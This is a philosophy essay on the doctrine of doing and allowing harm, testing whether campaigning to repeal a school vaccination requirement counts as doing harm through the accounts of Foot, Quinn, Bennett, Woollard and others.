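# Doing and allowing harm, and whether advocating the removal of restrictions counts as an act

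## What is being asked when someone calls advocacy an act?

Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm. Someone who watches a swimmer drown without throwing a life preserver allows harm. Many philosophers think that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which seems to match common sense. They call this claim the doctrine of doing and allowing. In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of a book-length defence of the doctrine, Jacob Blair (2015) explains that avoiding a personal loss may make it permissible to allow a harm even when avoiding the same loss would not make it permissible to inflict that harm.

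*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) points out that if the doctrine is false, there should be no objection to bombing civilians whenever that would lower the total number of deaths in a war. There should also be an outcry about the millions of children whom richer people leave to die of malnutrition, dehydration and measles. Consequentialists, who judge conduct only by how good or bad its results are, reject the doctrine. Nearly all deontologists, who hold that duties and rights can make an act wrong even when it would have the best results, accept it.

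The distinction is harder to apply when the conduct is speech. *Republican senator faults Trump vaccine policy for US measles deaths* (Aboulenein, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, the physician who chairs the US Senate's health committee, blamed misinformation and misguided policies for the deaths of three people from measles in Pennsylvania. His statement combines an accusation with claims about what people said, what officials decided and what caused the deaths, and any one of these could be true while another was false.

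### The repeal example

Such claims are easier to analyze using an invented case with fixed numbers, but similar cases do occur. Pedersen (2026) reports in *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* that in October 2026 a legal petition delayed an attempt by Florida's health department to end school requirements for certain vaccines.

In the invented case, a well-known speaker campaigns against a school vaccination requirement, and the legislature repeals it. Forecasters expect the repeal to cause 20 extra deaths over ten years. The repeal also frees 50,000 families a year from a rule they object to. The campaign raised the chance of repeal from 40% to 45%. The speaker contributed one of those five percentage points, and everyone else who took part contributed the other four.

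Multiplying each share of the probability by what repeal brings gives the expected effects:

| | Added chance of repeal | Expected extra deaths over ten years | Expected families freed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repeal, once it happens | – | 20 | 50,000 |
| The whole campaign | 5 points | 1 | 2,500 |
| The speaker alone | 1 point | 0.2 | 500 |

The figure of 0.2 deaths is the one-in-a-hundred chance of tipping the decision multiplied by the 20 deaths that follow if it tips. The speaker's small share reduces the expected deaths and the expected freedom in the same proportion, so every row has the same ratio of one death for every 25,000 family-years without the rule. Side effects aside, a consequentialist should therefore judge her contribution the same way as the repeal itself, whether they think the repeal is good or bad overall.

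Once the legislature has voted for repeal, though, it might well have done so anyway. Assuming the campaign could not have backfired, there is an 8 in 9 chance that the legislature would have repealed the requirement without it, and a 44 in 45 chance that it would have done so without the speaker. Nobody could find out afterwards whether she made the difference.

Several steps lie between her speeches and any death. She persuades some voters and legislators. The legislature votes to end the rule, and schools stop turning unvaccinated children away. Some parents who would have complied now leave their children unvaccinated. One of those children catches an infection and passes it on, and someone dies of it, possibly a child whose own parents never changed their behaviour. Legislators and parents make their own choices, and either group could have stopped this sequence by choosing differently.

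A campaigner who argues for keeping the requirement is also at the start of a causal chain, which runs through the legislature to families whose children a school refuses to admit. We must therefore be willing to ask the same questions about her as about the speaker who opposes the requirement.

### Three questions in one accusation

"Advocacy is an act" can mean that the speaker did something, that she did harm, or that she is responsible for the harm and perhaps did wrong. People who say it often establish only the weakest claim but act as if they had established the strongest. People who reply that it was "only speech" tend to make the same mistake in reverse.

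In the everyday sense, an act is something a person performs and an omission is a person's not performing something. She gave speeches, so she plainly acted. But this tells us very little about how her speeches bear on the deaths. Suppose a man goes jogging while a woman drowns nearby, and he could have pulled her out. Jogging is an act, yet he merely allows her to drown.

A further question is whether the advocate did harm or allowed it. A person does harm when she produces it, for instance by starting the sequence of events that leads to it or by keeping that sequence going. She allows harm when she fails to prevent a harm that she could have prevented and did not produce. Neither answer settles whether she did wrong. A woman who kills an attacker in self-defence has done harm, but most people would say she was entitled to. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*,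 the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) gives a case in which allowing harm is wrong: a man can murder his child by allowing it to starve, just as he can by giving it poison.

The remaining question, about responsibility and wrongdoing, needs some care because the word "responsible" has several uses. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. Moral responsibility means being properly open to praise, blame or a demand for justification. A young child can cause a disaster and be too young to answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* also has the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, and in that sense he did the harm, but his ignorance gives him a strong defence against blame. (Liability is a further matter again. A person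 is liable if the costs of preventing or repairing a harm may fairly fall on her, and that can happen without any blame.)

Moral responsibility isn't the same as wrongdoing either. The woman who killed her attacker is a competent adult who knew what she was doing, so people may properly ask her to justify the killing, and she can.

If the speaker has read the forecast of 20 deaths and has no good reason to doubt it, she cannot use the switch-flipper's defence. She might still say that the legislature would probably have voted the same way without her. That defence concerns causal responsibility, and it would be just as good if she had been hoping for the deaths. Or she might say that freeing 50,000 families a year was worth it. That is a justification, and it concedes for the sake of argument that she has something to justify. Evidence that defeats one of these three defences may not affect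 the others.

### Doing by omission, allowing by action

Foot thought that the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not generally match the distinction between acts and omissions. She observed that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance will generally spoil it, and that it would be odd to say he merely allowed it to be spoiled. His absence seems to count as doing rather than allowing, even though it is an omission. If she is right, we cannot always tell whether someone did harm or allowed it by looking at how they moved.

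The best-known case in the opposite direction comes from Jonathan Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980). A man has given his accountant full power of attorney. He learns that the accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of the man's income to pay for a village's well. He phones the accountant and tells him not to, and the village doesn't get its well. Making a phone call is clearly an act, but here it seems to amount to not giving money away, just as most people don't give money to most villages.

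Both cases can be disputed. The actor's absence spoils the play because he was supposed to be in it, while other people who stayed off the stage that night spoiled nothing. So the verdict may rest on his duty to appear and have little to do with causation. Bennett noticed this pattern in ordinary words for doing and letting. Whether someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was that person's job. "Omit" has the same problem, since we rarely speak of people omitting to do things they had no reason to do. (Here, an omission is simply not performing an action, whether or not there was a reason to perform it.) Bennett wanted to distinguish doing from letting without first making a moral judgment. His test depends on how many of the man's possible bodily movements would have stopped the payment. Few would have, so the phone call counts as active.

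He thought nobody sees the faintest moral difference between making that call and never sending the money, and he took the pair of cases as evidence that the line between active and passive conduct has no moral weight of its own. But he was uneasy about how easily he had reached this conclusion. A critic could answer that the man is only allowing harm in both versions, in which case the comparison doesn't count against the doctrine of doing and allowing. There are several rival accounts of how to draw the line, and the donor does harm on some of them and only allows it on others.

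Arguments about policy face a further difficulty because "allow" can mean either to permit a choice or to fail to prevent a harm. A legislature that repeals a vaccination requirement allows parents to skip the vaccine in the sense that it permits them to, which Foot set aside as a special case that involves authority. A speaker who says "we only allowed people to decide" describes this permission accurately but does not address any deaths that follow. A repeal also removes a barrier, meaning anything that would stop a harmful sequence of events if left in place, and philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier is a doing, an allowing or something else.

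Not every harm fits neatly under "doing" or "allowing". Foot mentions a large class of things that people "bring about", such as a man's death when somebody gets him to sea in a leaky boat. Somebody could get him to sea by persuasion alone. Some conduct may also both do and allow harm, as the philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2003. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* treat such mixed conduct as falling outside "allowing" for moral purposes, which is why philosophers often write "merely allowing".

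### Intention, probability and difficulty

Three other contrasts get mixed up with this one, partly because they often travel with it.

One is the contrast between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. A driver who runs someone over by accident kills without intending to, while a man who watches a child drown so that he can inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with gravediggers who hand out the same oil to drum up business. The gravediggers aim at the deaths and the merchants don't, but both groups kill. The merchants show that conduct can be unacceptable even when the harm is only foreseen, but foreseen harm doesn't always make conduct unacceptable. Foot remarks that people think it all right to raise a country's level of education even though they can predict from statistics that more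 suicides will follow. The speaker in the repeal example aims at freeing families and foresees 20 deaths. Her state of mind matters a great deal to how we judge her, but it doesn't determine whether the deaths are something she does or something she allows.

A low probability of harm can't turn a doing into an allowing, though the single percentage point the speaker added may well bear on how much she has to answer for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poisoner who slips small doses into her victim's meals, with a 20% chance that the poison won't kill him. If he dies, she has killed him. By contrast, someone who is the only person able to water a plant, and doesn't, guarantees its death by an omission. A marksman who hits one time in a hundred has still shot somebody when he hits, though his bullet can be examined afterwards and the speaker's advocacy leaves no such evidence.

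Difficulty, the last of the three, is different from the distinction the doctrine draws, although avoiding killing people is usually easy and saving them is usually burdensome. Saving someone may only require throwing a life preserver, which takes a second. It may take great self-control not to kill a person who has treated one appallingly, and a driver whose brakes have failed might have to cling to a tree to keep a light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian. The speaker could have stayed silent with no physical effort, though perhaps with a troubled conscience if she believed the requirement was unjust. How hard it would have been for her to act otherwise is relevant to blame, and would be equally relevant if her fault had been keeping quiet about a danger she knew of.

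People's moral judgments also affect whether they say someone did harm or allowed it, although "doing harm" cannot simply mean "harming wrongly". If it did, the question of whether doing harm is worse than allowing it would be settled by definition, and justified killing in self-defence would be a contradiction in terms. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found this effect of moral judgment in experiments published in 2008, and a 2020 study by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues points the same way for decisions at the end of life. If that carries over to arguments about vaccines, two listeners could agree on every step from the speech to the deaths and still disagree about whether the speaker "did harm", because one of them disapproved of the campaign before anyone fell ill.

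## How do philosophers draw the line between doing harm and allowing it?

If disapproval can push people towards saying that someone "did" harm, we want a test that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Philosophers have proposed at least half a dozen. All of them count holding a swimmer under water as doing harm and failing to throw a life preserver as allowing it. But each gives an answer that almost nobody can accept in at least one case, usually a contrived one.

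The contrived cases are worth considering because a campaigner's connection to a death is odd in many of the same ways. Other people may be ready to take her place, and a protection may disappear without anyone touching the victim.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The obvious proposal is that people who do harm cause it, while people who allow harm don't. This would explain why doing harm is worse, since it is hard to see how someone could be responsible for something she didn't cause.

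The difference between doing and allowing harm can't be that only doing harm causes it, because on most current theories of causation a failure to act can also be a cause. Suppose a man promises to water a friend's plants and forgets, and they die. He let them die, but on these theories his failure to water them was a cause of their death. Counterfactual theories hold, roughly, that A causes B if B would not have happened without A, and the plants would have lived if he had watered them. On J. L. Mackie's theory, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the effect, even if other sets would have been enough too. The man's failure belongs to such a set, along with the dry soil and the warm room.

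Perhaps "cause" has a narrower sense that applies only to people who do harm, not to those who allow it. Bronner took this view in 2018, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it remains unclear how to spell out that sense. Bennett had already complained in 1980 that when "cause" takes a person as its subject, as in "he caused the door to close", people have no clear theory of the word and rely on what sounds right.

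The distinction also seems to apply in some cases that involve no causing. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, takes two from Bennett. One woman puts people in danger just by telling the Gestapo where they are hiding, and another leaves them in danger by not lying about it. The people's capture would be a later effect of the telling, but their danger isn't an effect of it. Given what the Gestapo want, being in danger consists in the Gestapo knowing where they are.

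### What would have happened without the agent?

A more promising idea is to check whether the harm would have happened without the agent. Shelly Kagan, who doubts that any version of the distinction will hold up, considered the simplest such test, which is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. A swimmer whose head someone pushes under water would have been better off, while a swimmer whom a bystander fails to rescue would have drowned anyway.

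Kagan then describes a king whose younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs for food. The king refuses, and the brother starves. Had the king never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so this test counts the king as doing harm, when clearly he only lets his brother starve.

In another of Kagan's cases, a king stabs his queen in the thigh while saving her from choking. She is better off than she would have been without him, but he has still stabbed her. Woollard concludes that the test must be about a particular harm, not the victim's overall welfare. Likewise, in the repeal example, the freedom that 50,000 families gain may justify the 20 deaths, but the deaths are still a harm that somebody did or allowed.

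We could deal with the starving brother by asking what would have happened if the agent had been absent. Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the original 2002 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, objects with the case of an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the victim to death in the same way at the same time, so on this test Franz merely allowed the death.

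If the legislature repeals the requirement, it would almost certainly have done so without the speaker. The absence test would then classify her as allowing the deaths, but only for a reason that also classifies Franz as allowing harm. So even if the repeal would have happened anyway, that doesn't show that she merely allowed the deaths.

In 1977, Alan Donagan drew the line by asking how things would have gone if the agent had left the course of nature alone. In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett takes this to mean imagining the agent's power to act switched off, as if she were asleep or on autopilot. This test usually gives sensible answers, but an unusual case causes trouble for it. Henry feels a muscle spasm coming that would jerk his hand into an alarm button, so he holds his hand down. With his agency switched off, the alarm would have sounded, so on Donagan's test he makes it stay silent.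 Most people would say that he just refrained from setting it off.

Howard-Snyder gives another case, in which a man wakes to see a large rock rolling towards him. If he gets out of the way, it will gain speed and kill some children further down the hill, so he tenses his muscles and stands his ground. The rock stops against him and injures him badly. His body would have stopped the rock even if he had stayed asleep, so on Donagan's test he only allowed it to stop.

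Kagan points out that if we keep refining the question, we end up with no distinction between doing and allowing harm. If we ask only whether the harm would have happened had the agent behaved differently, then someone who watches Maude drown when he could have saved her also does harm.

### Foot's four relations to a harmful sequence

In 1984 Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, proposed looking at how the harm actually came about. We think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, much as a coroner does in stating what someone died of. Once we have picked out the sequence, we can ask how a given person is related to it. Across several papers Foot distinguished four relations, which are easiest to see with an occupied car on a slope above a cliff:

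- Initiating: someone pushes the parked car, and it starts to roll.
- Sustaining: the car is rolling to a halt, and someone gives it another shove.
- Enabling: a rock in the car's path would stop it, and someone kicks the rock away.
- Forbearing to prevent: the car is rolling, and someone who could put a rock in its path doesn't.

Initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it. Enabling counts as allowing even when it plainly involves an action, such as kicking a rock away.

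This takes care of Franz. His victim died from what Franz did, and the sequence that Hans would have started never began.

Sometimes there is no single sequence to pick out. Foot mentions a traveller in the desert with two enemies, one of whom bores a hole in his water barrel while the other fills it with brine. She left cases like this unsettled because she thought them complex and perhaps rare. They are more common in politics, where most results have many contributors.

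Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, criticized both Foot and Bennett. His case against Foot concerns a man who has always fired up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. Surely the man only allowed the death, yet there seems to have been no sequence already under way for him to allow, since the neighbour was warm when the man left.

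Samuel Rickless replied that there was a sequence, made up of the worsening weather and an old man who couldn't light his own furnace. Woollard agrees, and adds that it doesn't matter when the sequence starts. If you drive past a trapped man without freeing him, knowing that a boulder is going to crush him, you allow his death whether the boulder is already rolling or starts several hours later. The distinction depends on whether your conduct is part of the sequence or only a condition that lets it continue.

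That helps, but it doesn't explain why the unlit furnace isn't part of the sequence. Quinn suspected that we leave it out simply because not lighting a furnace is a failure to act. If so, Foot's account depends on the contrast between action and inaction, which she had meant to avoid. In 2008, Woollard judged the account promising but incomplete.

Counting every case of enabling as allowing raises a further problem. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out in 2000 that in many guns the trigger releases a catch that holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger therefore removes a barrier, yet shooting someone is clearly doing harm.

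### Quinn's most direct contribution

On Quinn's own account, a person does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. To find her most direct contribution, we set aside anything that explains the harm only by explaining something else she did or failed to do.

Woollard's overview *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates this with two cases. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees Charlie trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. She drives on, and he dies. Driving is an action, but it explains Charlie's death only by explaining why she didn't free him. Her most direct contribution to his death is that she didn't free him, so she allows it. In the second, the boulder blocks the road and she pushes it towards Charlie to get through. Her most direct contribution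 is the push, so she does harm.

Quinn also thought that people can do harm while sitting still. Suppose a man is on a train to rescue some drowning people and notices someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train, but he chooses not to because he wants to reach the drowning people. Quinn thought that this man kills the person on the track, because he is using the train's movement to achieve his aim. If he had left the train running for some unrelated reason and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, he would merely have let the person die.

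The passenger behaves the same way in both versions, and the same person dies. The only difference is what he wants from the train, so his intention helps determine whether he did harm or allowed it. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to keep intention separate from the distinction between doing and allowing.

Bennett's more basic objection is that Quinn doesn't explain what makes something an action. Pushing the boulder looks like one, but we could equally describe it as failing to leave the boulder where it was. When the donor phones his accountant to stop the payment for the village's well, his most direct contribution is the phone call, so under Quinn's rule he does harm, although many people think he is merely not giving. Quinn allowed that cases of withdrawing aid might need "special amendments", but he never supplied them.

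### Bennett's count of alternatives

Bennett tries to explain the difference between acting and not acting without using either word. Suppose a car goes over a cliff, and we know everything about the situation except what one man, John, was doing. Bennett asks for the least we need to add about John to explain the crash. If the car was already rolling, it is enough to add that John didn't put a rock in its way, whatever else he was doing. If the car was parked, we have to add that he pushed it hard enough to start it moving. Bennett calls the first fact negative and the second positive. John allows the crash if the least informative fact that completes the explanation is negative, and he makes the crash happen if that fact is positive.

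The word "not" doesn't reliably show which facts are negative. Bennett demonstrates this by inventing a verb, "to pormit", so that John pormits a car with a rock when he doesn't put the rock in its way. "John pormitted the car with the rock" contains no "not", but it states the same fact as "John did not put the rock in the car's way".

Instead he pictures every way John could have moved at that moment as a point in a square. A line separates the movements after which the car crashes from those after which it survives. If the car was parked, hardly any of John's possible movements would have sent it over the cliff, so the crash region is tiny and pushing the car is a positive fact. If the car was already rolling, nearly all his possible movements lead to the crash, and only a few dozen kinds of shove or kick would have put the rock in place to stop it.

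Bennett compares the two sides of the line by how specific the movements are, since each side has infinitely many points and counting them wouldn't help. Each movement that would put the rock in place has an "echo", an equally specific movement that looks like an attempt to shift the rock but misses it. Together the echoes take up as much of the square as the rescuing movements do, but they fill only a small corner of the crash region.

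A person does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost nothing else he could have done would have killed it. If he leaves the slug in the path of a car, he only lets it die, because it would have died whatever he did, with few exceptions.

The standard objection to Bennett's test uses two cases in which Bill's life depends on whether Henry moves. In the first, metallic dust is settling on a tiny electric circuit. If Henry stays perfectly still, the dust will complete the circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement will prevent it. Nearly everything Henry could do would save Bill, so by Bennett's test he kills Bill by keeping still. In the second, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all. Nearly everything he could do would lead to Bill's death, so by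 the same test he merely allows it if he waves an arm. Most people would say the opposite in both cases. They also tend to think that Henry may keep still and let the dust settle if that is the only way to save five other people, but that he may not set off the motion detector to save five.

In Howard-Snyder's version, a camper hides and watches a raccoon eat his food when he could scare it off by ringing a bell. He allows it to eat. In a second case, he is surrounded by bells, so that any movement would make a noise, and he again keeps still. It is hard to believe that the extra bells turn his allowing into a doing.

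Bennett replies that keeping still is almost never the only way to bring about a result, so people get used to treating it as allowing and do the same in cases where it isn't. He asks us to imagine Henry straining to stay motionless because he wants the explosion. He also describes someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest, where any movement would let her breathe. If he sits still until she suffocates, he has surely killed her. These examples show that a person can do harm by not moving, but they give little reason to think that Henry kills anyone if he is relaxed while he keeps still.

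The Sassan case, also from Howard-Snyder, is harder to explain away. Sassan, an assassin, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could turn his gun on Baxter, but he shoots Victor. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so by Bennett's test he only allowed the death.

Bennett answered that we should ask about Victor's dying at that exact moment, since without Sassan he would have died slightly later. Howard-Snyder changes the story so that Baxter's bullet would have arrived at the same instant. Someone might then insist that we ask about Victor's death by that particular bullet, so she gives Baxter a switch that fires Sassan's own gun.

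In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard attributes the problem to an assumption that Bennett's test shares with Kagan's and Donagan's: that anyone who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens. If Baxter is behind a bulletproof shield, nothing Sassan does can save Victor, but if Sassan shoots Victor, Sassan has still killed him. Woollard's diagnosis seems right, and it suggests that how a harm came about matters more than what else might have caused it.

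Bennett came to think that his own account and Donagan's "share the truth between them". On this view, people are confident that someone merely allowed a harm when nearly anything she could have done would have led to it and it would also have happened if she had not exercised her agency. When only one of these conditions holds, people are unsure.

### Woollard's substantial facts

Woollard's 2015 book combines Foot's idea of sequences with an idea of positive and negative facts drawn partly from Bennett. She asks whether a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm or only a condition for it. Blair sets out Woollard's account in steps.

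We first find the fact about the agent that the harm depends on, then the facts that connect it to the harm. A fact is substantial if it involves some change or addition to the world. This includes all positive facts, and negative facts that run against our normal presuppositions. Other negative facts are non-substantial. If every fact in the chain from agent to victim is substantial, the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm, and she does harm. If any fact in the chain is non-substantial, her behaviour is normally only a condition for that sequence, and she allows harm.

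A woman who pushes a car over a cliff counts as doing harm, because the push and the rolling are both positive facts. If she fails to put a rock in the way of a rolling car, she allows harm, because the crash depends on two negative facts, that she didn't move the rock and that no rock was there. Kicking away a rock that would have stopped the car also counts as allowing harm. The kick is a positive fact about her, but it leads to the crash only through the absence of the rock. Foot's absent actor counts as doing harm even though his absence is a negative fact, because everyone presupposes that actors turn up for their performances.

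If the driver owned the rock and had put it there to protect himself, kicking it away seems quite different, and Woollard classes it as doing harm. She calls the absence of a barrier a relatively substantial fact if the barrier belonged to the victim, if it belonged to someone else who had legitimately authorized its use to protect him, or if the victim had a claim to it based on more than his need for it.

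The clause about ownership is based on Woollard's view that doing harm is a way of intruding on what belongs to another person, starting with his body. A driver who relies on his own rock needs nothing from the woman who kicks it away, because he would have been safe if she had left him and his things alone. If the rock had been hers, his safety would have depended on her continuing to lend it.

Blair first objects to Woollard's appeal to "normal presuppositions". A woman who is fed up with car thieves takes out her brake cable, and a thief steals the car and dies. She seems to have done harm, and on Woollard's account this is because we presuppose that cars have brakes. But in a neighbourhood where everyone removes their brake cables and the thieves know it, the missing cable is no longer surprising, so the account implies that she merely allows the death. It also implies that in a war zone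 where bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air have become routine, someone who sets one off only allows people to suffocate.

The same problem would arise with vaccines. Suppose an unvaccinated classroom counts as a substantial fact only where people presuppose that classrooms are vaccinated. Then the first campaigner to get a requirement repealed might do harm, while the twentieth, making the same speeches, merely allows it.

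In another of Blair's cases, a man pushes a car and sets off a landslide, which washes away an unowned rock that would have stopped the car. Because the push leads to the crash through the rock's absence, he would seem to have allowed the crash, even though he pushed the car. Woollard replies that the death doesn't depend on the push only through the missing rock, since the driver would still have died because of the push if someone else had removed the rock at the last minute. Blair answers with the case of a stabbing, which kills by stopping blood from reaching the brain. If something else had already stopped the blood, the death wouldn't have depended on the knife, so by Woollard's reasoning, stabbing someone in the heart looks like allowing him to die. She could say that we presuppose a flow of blood, but that brings back the problem with the brake cables.

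### A speaker who never touches the victim

No account here survives all of its counterexamples. They do direct attention to different things, and so they raise different questions about the speaker in the repeal example:

| Account | What it looks at | Question about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Causal view | Whether the conduct caused the harm | Did her speeches contribute to the deaths? |
| Kagan's test | A world without the agent | Would the repeal have passed if she had never existed? |
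| Donagan's test | A world where the agent's agency is switched off | Would it have passed if she had slept through the campaign? |
| Foot | The agent's relation to the actual sequence | Did she start or sustain what killed the child, or help to remove something in its way? |
| Quinn | The agent's most direct contribution | Is that contribution a speech or a failure to do something? |
| Bennett | How many of the agent's alternatives lead to the harm | Would most other things she could have done have left the rule in place? |
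| Woollard | The chain of facts and who owns any missing barrier | Does the chain run through a missing protection, and whose was it? |

The table does not include physical contact. Foot remarks that having someone killed isn't strictly killing him but seems morally the same, and the woman who informs the Gestapo only talks. So having only spoken is not an adequate defense.

Bodily movement doesn't tell us much more. Bennett admits that his measure registers things like "vibrations of the larynx" but not the descriptions that make conduct important, such as betraying someone or keeping faith with her. A rehearsal in an empty room and a speech to the legislature could involve the same vibrations. Sassan and Franz show that doing harm doesn't become allowing it just because many others would willingly have done it instead.

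The actual sequence of events matters more, and the speaker's place in it is open to dispute. She didn't create the infection, but she persuaded other people to remove the rule that blocked it. Someone who hires a killer also acts through another person's choice, but the killer intends the death, whereas the legislators and parents in the repeal example need not want anyone to fall ill.

Ownership is the least familiar of these features, and it may matter a good deal. In 2008 Woollard suggested that removing a barrier is part of the harmful sequence if the barrier is in use against the harm and isn't the remover's own resource. A school vaccination requirement seems to be such a barrier, at least if it doesn't count as the legislature's own resource. Her 2015 account is stricter. The protection must belong to the victim or to someone who has authorized it for the victim, or the victim must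 have a claim to it that goes beyond need. On that account, whether repealing the requirement does harm to a child who dies of the infection could depend on whether she had a claim to her classmates' vaccination or only needed it.

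## Is doing harm harder to justify than allowing it?

Even if the speaker in the repeal example does harm to the children who die, she may not have more to justify than if she had merely allowed their deaths. That depends on whether the doctrine of doing and allowing is true. The most famous argument against the doctrine uses an example involving two men and a bathtub.

### Smith and Jones

The philosopher James Rachels published the argument in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his young cousin too, but he finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels's reasoning goes roughly like this:

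1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, then in any two cases that differed only in this way, the killing would be worse.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

If most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, Rachels concludes, other factors must explain it.

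The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects replies to each premise. Scott Hill (2018) denies that the cases are exactly alike. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith couldn't merely let his cousin die, because the boy wasn't in danger. Hill therefore adds a man who finds his cousin drowning and kills him rather than letting him die. He thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Another explanation is that someone who insists on killing a boy who is about to die anyway seems to want the killing for its own sake, which is repellent whatever we think of the doctrine.

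Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally on a par. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. If she is right, the two men differ in their liability, but someone could accept that and still think they behaved equally badly.

Shelly Kagan objects to the third premise, even though he rejects the doctrine himself. The premise depends on the assumption that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases where nothing else varies. Kagan traces this to what he calls the additive assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But it is unclear why the factors should add up rather than multiply or combine in some more complicated way.

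He also points out that the same method can prove the opposite, given a pair of cases in which killing seems much worse. Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) has such a pair. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on in the first version but may not push the boulder in the second. If the bathtub cases show that killing is never worse in itself, then by the same reasoning these cases show that it sometimes is. Both conclusions can't be true, so a single pair of cases can't settle the matter.

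Quinn's reply is the most useful for thinking about policy. He reads the doctrine as a claim about how hard it is to justify a harm, not how bad an unjustified harm is. He compares it to the right not to have people enter your home without permission. The police can override that right more easily than ordinary citizens can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Smith and Jones have no justification, so we should expect them to look equally bad.

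To test the doctrine, we need a case where the agent has a good reason to do or allow harm. Foot describes a driver who is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide and can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think he may not do this, but that he may leave one person to drown in order to save five others.

On Quinn's reading, the doctrine implies that the freedom of 50,000 families has to count for more to justify 20 deaths if the speaker does the harm than if she only allows it. This reading doesn't imply that an advocate who does harm without justification is worse than an official who allows the same harm without justification.

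### Rights against interference

Defenders of the doctrine also need to explain why doing harm should be harder to justify than allowing it. Foot appeals to the difference between negative rights (against interference) and positive rights (to goods or services). Doing harm violates a negative right, whereas allowing harm violates at most a positive one, and interfering with people generally requires more justification than not helping them.

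Foot's ranking of rights may only restate the doctrine in different words. Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2012), objects that Foot supports the ranking only with intuitions about a few cases. Alastair Norcross had suggested that we may think the right not to be poisoned is stronger than the right to be fed only because we already think killing is worse than letting die.

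Liu's own proposal is to count the evils involved. When someone dies because nobody helped her, she loses her life and her authority over it. If someone kills her, she also suffers an unjust interference with her authority over herself. Killing therefore involves one more evil, which even a consequentialist could count among the results. This count isn't obviously right, because a drowning man might claim some authority over whether a bystander throws him a life preserver, and then her refusal would violate his authority too. Liu discusses this objection and denies that the cases are parallel.

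Quinn offers a deeper reason for ranking negative rights first. Suppose others may kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose. He would be safe only when his loss was greater than their gain. His refusal would never make a difference, and his body would in effect belong to the community. Quinn thinks a person's body is their own only if their say over it sometimes overrides the greater needs of others.

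Frances Howard-Snyder calls Quinn's argument "a funny sort of defense". Quinn shows that some rights have to take priority, but he hasn't shown that they must be rights against doing harm. His argument doesn't rule out silly alternatives, such as ranking the rights of children above those of adults, or rights concerning the upper half of the body above rights concerning the lower half.

Woollard tries to fill this gap by asking what it takes for something to belong to a person. My car wouldn't really be mine if other people were free to drive it or take it apart whenever they needed to. Others can impose on what is mine in two ways. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on him causally. If morality requires a driver to save a pedestrian from a falling tree, his need imposes on her normatively, because she must use her body or belongings to help him.

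Genuine ownership requires some protection from both causal and normative imposition. This justifies a constraint against doing harm, which protects us from the first, and permission to allow some harms, which protects us from the second. Ranking the upper half of the body above the lower half would protect us from neither. The argument relies on Woollard's account of the line between doing and allowing, so the objections to that account also count against the argument.

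I think this is the best of the defences from rights, but it leaves open how strong the constraint is. Woollard accepts that others may sometimes take what belongs to a person, so long as their need doesn't settle the matter automatically. The two kinds of imposition also support opposite sides in the repeal example. Parents who object to the vaccination requirement can say that it puts their children's bodies at the service of other people, while the parents of a child who catches the infection can say that something has intruded on her body.

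Kamm emphasizes what the victim loses. A person whom others let die loses only life he would have had with their help, and he has a weaker claim to that life than to life he would have had without it.

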